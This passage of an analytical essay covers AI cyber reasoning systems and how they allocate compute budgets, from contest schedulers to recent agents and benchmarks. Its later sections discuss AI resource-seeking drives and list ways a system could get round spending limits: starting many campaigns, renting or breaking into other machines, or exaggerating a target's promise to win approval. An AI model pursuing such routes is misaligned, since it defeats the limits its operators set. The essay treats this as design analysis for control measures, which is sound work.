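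The practice rounds support this. In the second one, Buttercup failed after three of 18 targets because of a problem with the length of a filename. Its engineers, not Buttercup itself, learned from the failure. When they later reproduced the round, Buttercup succeeded on every target. In the third practice round, it found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 targets.

Teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge adapted to the organisers' measurements too. The organisers had padded each program with a PDF file and unnecessary calculations, so that a patch's small overhead wouldn't look large beside a tiny program. Teams could discover during testing that deleting this padding saved memory and time. Several finalists' patched programs used fewer resources than the originals, which left room to add the generic defences the organisers had hoped to discourage.

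This answer is awkward because the team and its software stopped working together just as the scored run began. For the next 143 hours, only the software could adapt, and it could adapt much less than the two had together. The team is the obvious place to look for goals over two years, but during a single night of the final it could only watch.

### The system as a group agent

A company can follow a policy that no single employee would have chosen, and perhaps a cyber reasoning system can similarly have goals that none of its parts has. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. One of their examples is a simple robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright.

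Mechanical Phish roughly meets these conditions. Farnsworth, its database, recorded which programs were in play and what had crashed. The priorities and submission rules favoured exploits and working patches, and the Workers and Ambassador could act on them. No component met all three conditions alone, since Meister couldn't submit anything, Scriba couldn't find anything, and Farnsworth only stored data.

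An agent's parts don't have to be agents themselves, since the robot's wheels and cameras don't have goals. A fuzzer could therefore be part of an agent even though it has no goals of its own, unlike the people in the groups that List and Pettit are mainly interested in.

List and Pettit also require a reasonable degree of consistency, which a group can lack even if every member is consistent. Suppose three language models vote on a patch, and the system should submit it only if the flaw is real and the patch removes its cause.

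| | Is the flaw real? | Does the patch remove its cause? | Submit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for submitting the patch, but a majority also votes against submitting it. The system could avoid this contradiction by voting only on the reasons and deriving the decision from them. It would then submit a patch that two of its three models had rejected. List and Pettit take cases like this to show that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members, and they rely heavily on this point in arguing that some groups are agents in their own right.

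The real systems sometimes lacked this consistency. Mechanical Phish sent different patches for the same program in different rounds, losing points each time, because of a timing fault between the parts that chose and submitted patches. Price and colleagues describe another finalist that, at least twice, replaced a working exploit with a generic one that failed. These faults suggest that the systems were rather loosely unified agents, if they were agents at all. They don't rule out group agency, since people also undermine their own aims by mistake.

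### The homunculus objection

Looking for one component that holds the goals is open to an old objection from the philosophy of mind. If we explain vision by saying that a little man, or homunculus, inside the head watches a screen, we still have to explain how the little man sees. Similarly, if Mechanical Phish had goals because Meister had them, we still have to explain what gave Meister its goals.

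Meister ranked jobs by rules that Shellphish had written, and nothing in the known rules looks like a wish to win.

Dennett replies in *Brainstorms* (1978) that an inner decider is harmless if it does less than the whole it helps explain. We can explain intelligent behaviour by describing a committee of narrow specialists, but not by positing an inner expert with all the abilities of the whole. So we can credit Meister with ordering jobs, but it is a mistake to credit Meister, Scriba or a worker agent with the goals of the entire system and end the explanation there. The designers are an exception, because almost everyone already accepts that people have goals.

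### Replacing one part at a time

A thought experiment can make the disagreement more concrete: suppose we replace one part with the simplest rule that still does its basic job, leave everything else alone, and see what coordinated behaviour disappears. The replacement has to do the basic job because losing an essential part can make the system fail even if the goals lie elsewhere. Nobody thinks the goals lie in the power supply, yet cutting the power would stop the system from earning anything for its findings, just as never submitting them would.

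| Part | Simple replacement | What the system would lose | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Equal shares for every target, with jobs run in order of arrival | Moving machines to promising crashes and dropping finished targets | Find, prove and patch flaws, though probably fewer |
| Worker agents | One request to a model for each input or patch | Changing approach after a failure | Fuzz programs and patch simple flaws |
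| Submission rules | Send every result immediately | Holding back doubtful patches and filtering duplicates | Earn points for correct results, with larger penalties |
| Shared database | Each tool keeps its own results | Turning a fuzzer's crash into an exploit or a patch | Produce crashes that no other tool uses |
| Designers | No changes after the practice rounds | Fixing faults and responding to new rules | Everything it could already do |

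These are predictions, since nobody has run the experiment on a finalist. The scheduler prediction has some support from the earlier estimate that an equal split could have paid for fuzzing every harness in the AI Cyber Challenge. The loss from using simpler workers would depend on how many of the originals they replaced. Atlantis used several different patching agents, and Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that one misbehaving agent wouldn't bring down the system. Replacing all of them would do much more harm. The simple submission rule would change little for proofs, because the finalists already sent each new one as soon as possible.

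Removing the shared database would damage coordination more than simplifying the scheduler would, yet hardly anyone would say that a database has goals. The test therefore shows which parts coordination depends on, but a part can be essential to coordination without having a goal.

The design of Mechanical Phish gives some support to the view that goal-directedness during a run belongs to the whole system. None of its components contained a plan for getting from a crash to a submitted exploit, though the people who arranged them had one.

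If the designers were replaced, by contrast, the loss might not show until something went wrong. Without its engineers' work between rounds, Buttercup would probably have failed again on the next long filename. When it stopped scoring in the third phase of the final, its engineers couldn't intervene, and it never recovered.

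## What changes when a language model sets the budget?

In the security systems of 2025 and 2026, a language model may make some of the allocation decisions, such as how to rank the files in a project or when to give up on a lead, but a person or a fixed rule still limits the total budget. When researchers let models divide a whole budget, the models did it rather badly.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, RoboDuck had already given a language model some control over the budget. The model judged how likely each report was to be real, but Theori's cut-off of 20% determined how many reports got an agent.

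### Ranking files before a search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a model more of this work when searching for unknown flaws in widely used software. Claude first scores each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.

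Separate agents then work down the list from the top. Each focuses on a different file and runs inside a container with no internet access. An agent reads the code, identifies a possible bug and runs the program to test for it. It stops when it has a bug report with a working proof, or when it concludes that there is no bug. A final agent checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

The same model therefore does three jobs that Mechanical Phish divided among Meister, its Workers and Scriba. This makes it harder to say that the goals lie in the scheduler rather than the worker, because the two differ mainly in their instructions. But Anthropic's researchers wrote those instructions and set the order of the steps.

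They also chose the projects and ran the procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 each, and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but a scheduler has to budget for the whole search because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

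Claude's ranking is a prediction in the sense used earlier, but Claude makes it before any agent starts, and the procedure has no step for revising it. Even if the first 50 agents found all their bugs in files with a score of 3, the order would stay the same. The ranking would therefore fail Kenton and colleagues' test, although an agent working on one file could still adapt to what it found there. Running the same agents in random order would show how much the ranking contributes.

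### Google's and OpenAI's agents

Big Sleep, an agent from Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, began with a narrower choice of what to examine. Google Project Zero describes a 2024 experiment in which people collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. The agent received a change and its description, then looked for related flaws that the change might have left unfixed. The team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search because it gave the models a concrete theory to start from.

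The agent still had a lot of freedom after that. In the successful run, it tried to adapt a test that came with the change, but the test needed a missing extension. The agent searched for a built-in substitute, picked generate_series and wrote a query that crashed SQLite. The flaw was only loosely related to the change that people had selected. The team then fuzzed SQLite for 150 processor-hours without finding the same flaw.

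By July 2025, Google was combining Big Sleep with threat intelligence, which is information about what attackers are doing. Google Cloud reported that the combination had foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw, and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly done so. The intelligence presumably narrowed the search before the agent began.

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first reads a whole repository and writes a threat model covering the project's design and security aims. The agent, which ran on GPT-5 at launch, then inspects code changes, tries to trigger any flaw it suspects and proposes a patch for a person to review. OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security in March 2026.

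The threat model influences what the agent looks for, but a fixed rule sets the order in which it checks changes. According to Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026), the agent starts with the newest change and works backwards, which can take days on a large repository. OpenAI's tests suggest that about 1.2% of changes introduce bugs, or about 12 in every 1,000. A model that could pick out the riskiest changes might find those 12 sooner.

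The customer sets the outer limit. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the customer chooses the repositories and the type of scan, can edit the threat model, and pays for the tokens. Scanning pauses if the money runs out.

Other systems combine fixed and flexible steps in similar ways. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a tool from Mandiant, Google's security firm, whose specialised agents work in a set sequence, starting with one that maps the code.

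Deciding when to stop investigating a target can be harder than choosing where to start. PentesterLab (2026) describes a team's bug-hunting bot that at first tested a few things, accepted the first plausible explanation and moved on. Extra instructions didn't help. The team had to record everything the bot did, make it keep following up weak leads, and add an orchestrator to judge which targets to investigate further. According to PentesterLab, 77 reports were accepted or still under review, 35 were duplicates and 14 were rejected. Because the team made several changes, the improvements can't all be credited to the orchestrator.

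| System | What the model chooses | What people or fixed rules choose | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with Claude Mythos Preview | Order of files, steps within a file, when to give up | Projects, sequence of steps, one file for each agent | Number of runs, set by the researchers |
| Big Sleep in 2024 | What to inspect after reading a change | Which changes to start from | List of changes, set by the researchers |
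| Codex Security | Contents of the threat model, how to test a suspected flaw | Repositories, type of scan, newest changes first | The customer's funds |

### Six problems and one budget

None of these systems lets a model divide a fixed budget among competing targets, which schedulers in the AI Cyber Challenge had to do. The closest test is *R³-Bench*, from August 2026, which gives a model six problems and one budget to share among them. It has 50 of these contests in each of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without labels, and each correct answer earns a point.

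In one version, the model has no tools and the budget limits how much text it can produce. In the other, it works at a command line, and each action that does some computing, such as running a program, counts against the budget. The researchers measured how much each model used when it had no limit, then allowed it either 20% of that amount (strong pressure) or 80% (moderate pressure).

They also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, and used the results to calculate two comparison scores. The first is for equal allocation, where every problem gets a sixth of the budget. The second is for an "oracle" that uses data on how often the model solved each problem at each level. The oracle checks all 46,656 ways of giving each of six problems one of the five levels or nothing, and picks the best one that fits the budget.

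The main results cover six models in 72 combinations of model, subject, version and pressure. The oracle beat the model's own allocation in 71 combinations and tied in one, where Claude Opus 4.8 had a single budgeted action for six mathematics problems and so had almost nothing to allocate. Without tools, the oracle's average lead was 1.16 correct answers per contest.

Equal allocation also did surprisingly well. Under moderate pressure without tools, it beat the models' own allocation for three of the six models according to the abstract of *R³-Bench*, but for four according to the detailed results (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8). Under strong pressure, an equal split could be useless, as when it gave GPT-5.5 six tokens, a few words at most, for an abstract reasoning problem.

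These comparisons probably make the models look worse than they are. Equal allocation counts a problem as solved if any of the separate runs solved it within an equal share of the budget, whereas a model's contest score is an average over five attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem within that share. It would average 0.2 points on the problem even if it allocated its budget well. But ten separate runs would include at least one success 89% of the time, which would give equal allocation the full point. The oracle is fairer because it uses average success rates, but it still benefits from choosing budget levels that happened to do well in only five runs.

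The effect of problem order is better evidence of poor allocation. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, under both levels of pressure. Under strong pressure, the models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with 16.7% for an equal share. Since the order was random, the models were allocating output partly by position.

The researchers also added simple scheduling rules and reran three of the models with tools and under strong pressure. One rule made the model try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. The other added a limit on rechecking an answer that hadn't changed. At least one of the rules raised the score in six of nine combinations of model and subject.

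The first rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10, not far below the oracle's 4.90, but lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48. Both rules helped all three models with programming, probably because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is likely to help. Fuzzing gives similar feedback when it finds crashes or reaches new code, so a rule of trying every target early might suit a cyber reasoning system too.

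Under strong pressure, when the models missed problems that the oracle would have funded, they had usually spent the budget on other problems. Under moderate pressure, they had more often stopped after making partial progress, much like the first version of the bug-hunting bot. According to the people who read the logs, GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantively changed strategy in response to what they had found.

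A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it allocated a budget, so a team with an excellent flaw-finding model can't assume that it would also make a good scheduler. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may understate their ability, because the researchers ran both with their thinking modes switched off. Later models may also do better.

### Code that accounts for cost

*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes CostAda, a system that uses ordinary code to allocate the budget instead. CostAda searches for better programs and algorithms. A language model proposes candidates, an automatic test scores them, and a controller chooses which group of candidates the model should develop next.

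Some steps cost much more than others because they involve longer prompts or repeated attempts. CostAda gives a group of candidates credit for each step as follows:

credit = improvement in the best score / (1 + w × ln(1 + cost))

Cost is measured relative to a typical step, and w is the fraction of the budget already spent, subject to a small minimum. Suppose two steps each improve the best score by 0.03, but one costs six times as much as the other. Halfway through the budget, the cheaper step gets about 0.022 in credit and the more expensive one 0.015. At the end, they get 0.018 and 0.010. The controller favours groups with high recent credit and adds a bonus for groups that have had few turns. The bonus shrinks as the money runs out, so the controller explores less and relies more on those with high recent credit.

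Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove how badly a controller can do if it ignores cost. If ten groups offer equal improvements, but one costs $1 a step and the rest cost $20, such a controller may achieve only about 15% of the best possible result on a large budget. BandFuzz largely avoids this problem because every turn lasts about two minutes. The problem remains for language-model workers because their costs vary, so one RoboDuck agent might spend $0.50 checking a report and another $4.25 proving a flaw.

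On eight benchmarks with two models each, CostAda achieved the best final quality in all 16 cases. In 13 of them, it matched the strongest rival's final result with half the budget or less. This is good evidence that counting costs helps, but it doesn't show that code allocates a budget better than a language model would, because the rivals were other search systems. None of the reported tasks involved a contest like DARPA's.

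### Coordinating agents without a model in charge

PatchIsland, the patching system that Atlantis used in the AI Cyber Challenge, also leaves the allocation to fixed code, even though language models write the patches. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that tests each new crash against the existing patches. If one of them stops the crash, the coordinator treats the crash as a duplicate. Otherwise it sends the crash to a worker, which runs patching agents one after another until one succeeds.

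The builders fixed the order of the agents according to how often each had produced correct patches during development. They chose not to start all the agents at once and take the first patch to pass the tests, because some agents quickly produced patches that merely deleted a function or made it return early, and these would have been chosen too often. PatchIsland does run a few workers in parallel, but it gives them agents that use models from different companies, so that one company's rate limit is less likely to stop them all.

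PatchIsland ran its agents in a fixed order and produced patches that passed the automatic tests for 84 of 92 flaws. The first agent accounted for 91% of the successes. Running all five agents five times each would have patched 87. A scheduler that learned which agent suited each flaw would therefore have had little to gain on these flaws, except perhaps by saving time and money.

OSS-CRS, the framework that Chin and colleagues built for running cyber reasoning systems on ordinary machines, has even less central direction. Several systems can work on one project, sharing crashes, proofs and patches through a common folder. Each system checks the folder when it is ready and chooses its own next job. For example, if a fuzzing system saves a crash, a patching system can pick it up without being told to.

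Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding systems to this framework, and in the process removed the scheduler that Atlantis-C had used to move machines between harnesses. The three systems still found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. This shows that the rest of Atlantis could do useful work without the scheduler, but not how much difference the scheduler made, because nobody ran the same projects with it in place.

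### A limit outside the system

OSS-CRS does enforce spending limits centrally. The operator sets a dollar limit for each system in a configuration file. OSS-CRS then gives each system its own access key, much as Atlantis did for its modules, and sends all of the system's model calls through a proxy that adds up their cost. Once a system reaches its limit, the proxy rejects further requests from it. The systems can't communicate with one another directly, and each has fixed processor cores and a memory limit.

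The proxy runs outside the system it limits, so a working proxy would block requests over the budget even if an agent ignored the budget in its instructions or a fault in a scheduler's code made the scheduler miscount. When software is rebuilt for patch tests, OSS-CRS also counts the processor time against the system that requested the rebuild, so a system can't exceed its share by having the platform do its builds.

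This kind of limit applies whether or not the system has goals, and regardless of which part has them. It restricts what a system can do with a bad goal or a bad estimate, without changing the goal. A system limited to $50 could still spend all of it on one hopeless harness.

OSS-CRS lets an organisation use its own proxy, and Chin and colleagues note that enforcement of the limit then also depends on what that proxy can do.

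### Would a scheduler want more than its share?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that more computing power, energy and materials make nearly any goal easier to achieve, so a sufficiently capable system would try to get them unless its designers took care to prevent it. His examples include a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that acquiring resources is one of several steps that would help with a wide range of final goals. Even a limited goal may not remove the incentive, he argues, because a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips could keep using resources to check its count. Similarly, a system looking for one flaw in a program can stop once it has a proof of the flaw, but more computing would always help a little if the goal were to make sure that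 no flaws remain.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) adds that competition gives people who want good results a reason to build agents, even if tools would be safer. With a tool that only answers questions, people must choose what it computes. An agent can learn which data to examine, how long to think and which calculations to run, so it should give better answers as well as act more effectively.

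If Gwern is right, meta-level allocation is one of the areas where agency helps. The evidence so far is mixed. CAROL found more flaws than simpler schedulers, and CostAda got better results than its rivals for the same money. But BandFuzz barely beat the best of its own fuzzers, and in *R³-Bench* simple rules allocated better than some models did. Letting a system choose its own computations helps only if it chooses well, though its choices may well improve.

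Gwern's argument also doesn't by itself show that an allocator would seek a larger total budget. CostAda chooses how to allocate its budget but has no way to increase it. To seek more, an allocator would need to estimate the value of extra resources, have some way to obtain them, and have an objective that made obtaining them worthwhile. A scheduler that estimates the value of computation already meets the first condition, because the value of another machine-hour is also the most it should pay for one.

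Drexler replies that a task can come with a fixed budget, which is as much a part of the task as its deadline. On this view, Omohundro and Bostrom describe a kind of system that people don't have to build.

Whether a capable planner has a reason to get round its budget depends on its goal. A defender of Omohundro could argue that the planner would treat the budget as an obstacle, because if another $1,000 would find two more flaws, the limit prevents it from finding them. This argument applies to a system whose goal is to find as many flaws as possible. A system that aims only for the best result obtainable for $1,000 has no reason to get round the limit, though it may be difficult to make sure that training has produced this kind of system and not the other.

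### What the contests allowed

No known scheduler in either contest could raise its total budget, and the rules didn't reward attempts to do so. Scoring more points didn't earn a system more servers in the Cyber Grand Challenge, and overspending in the AI Cyber Challenge would have stopped a system from scoring.

Atlantis passed unspent money to later targets and used cloud funds to run its own model, but neither increased its total budget. The clearest case of anyone obtaining more resources was when the human organisers negotiated higher rate limits with Anthropic.

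The finalists also left about 62% of the available money unspent, although spending it wouldn't have lowered their scores. A system with a strong drive to use resources might have used this money first. But crashes, cautious limits and at least one configuration mistake explain much of the underspending, so it is weak evidence of what a more capable scheduler would do.

The contests therefore support Drexler's practical point that systems with fixed budgets and deadlines can find and patch flaws in real software. They hardly test Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction, which concerns systems that can work out how extra resources would help them and find a way to get those resources. No finalist's scheduler is known to have had both abilities.

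### Design changes that would matter

Giving the scheduler a way to buy machines would change this, especially if its objective counted only points. In the earlier example, after n failed machine-hours on target A, another hour was worth 7.0/(10 + n) points. After 90 failures, it would still be worth 0.07 points. Because the value never reaches zero, a scheduler that could rent any number of machines without losing points would always have a reason to rent another, even if its objective placed no value on resources themselves.

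Charging for the machines would make the scheduler eventually stop renting them. If a machine-hour cost $5 and the organisers deducted a point for every $25 spent, each hour would lower the score by 0.2 points. The scheduler would stop renting machines for A after 25 failures, when the expected gain had fallen to 0.2 points. This resembles Drexler's bounded service, but if the organisers set the charge too low, the scheduler would rent more machines than the results were worth.

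Another change would be to reward results with a larger budget. Suppose a scheduler has time for either a patch worth 5.25 points or a proof worth 1.75 points that also adds ten machine-hours to the budget, each worth 0.4 points. A scheduler that looked only one step ahead would choose the patch. One that planned further would choose the proof, because the proof and the extra hours are worth 5.75 points together. The second scheduler would be acquiring resources as a means to score points, though on a small and harmless scale.

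If a bug-hunting bot outside a contest could spend its own bounties on more model calls, it would similarly have a reason to prefer bugs that paid quickly. With Codex Security, the customer decides whether to pay for more scanning. Letting a model ask for more money wouldn't change this much, as long as a person had to approve each request. Even then, a model rewarded in training for how much work it completed might learn to exaggerate how promising a target was.

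An outside limit would still hold in all these cases if it covered every resource the system could use. A system with a cap on model calls could still rent servers, and capping those too would not stop it from using someone else's computer that it had broken into. Such a break-in is hard to dismiss when the system's job is finding ways into software, which is a good reason to run the agents in containers without internet access, as Anthropic did.

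A spending limit also has to cover all the campaigns a system can start. Chin and colleagues allowed $50 of model calls for each campaign, and people chose which campaigns to run. A system that could start its own campaigns could spend $5,000 by starting a hundred, without exceeding the limit on any of them.
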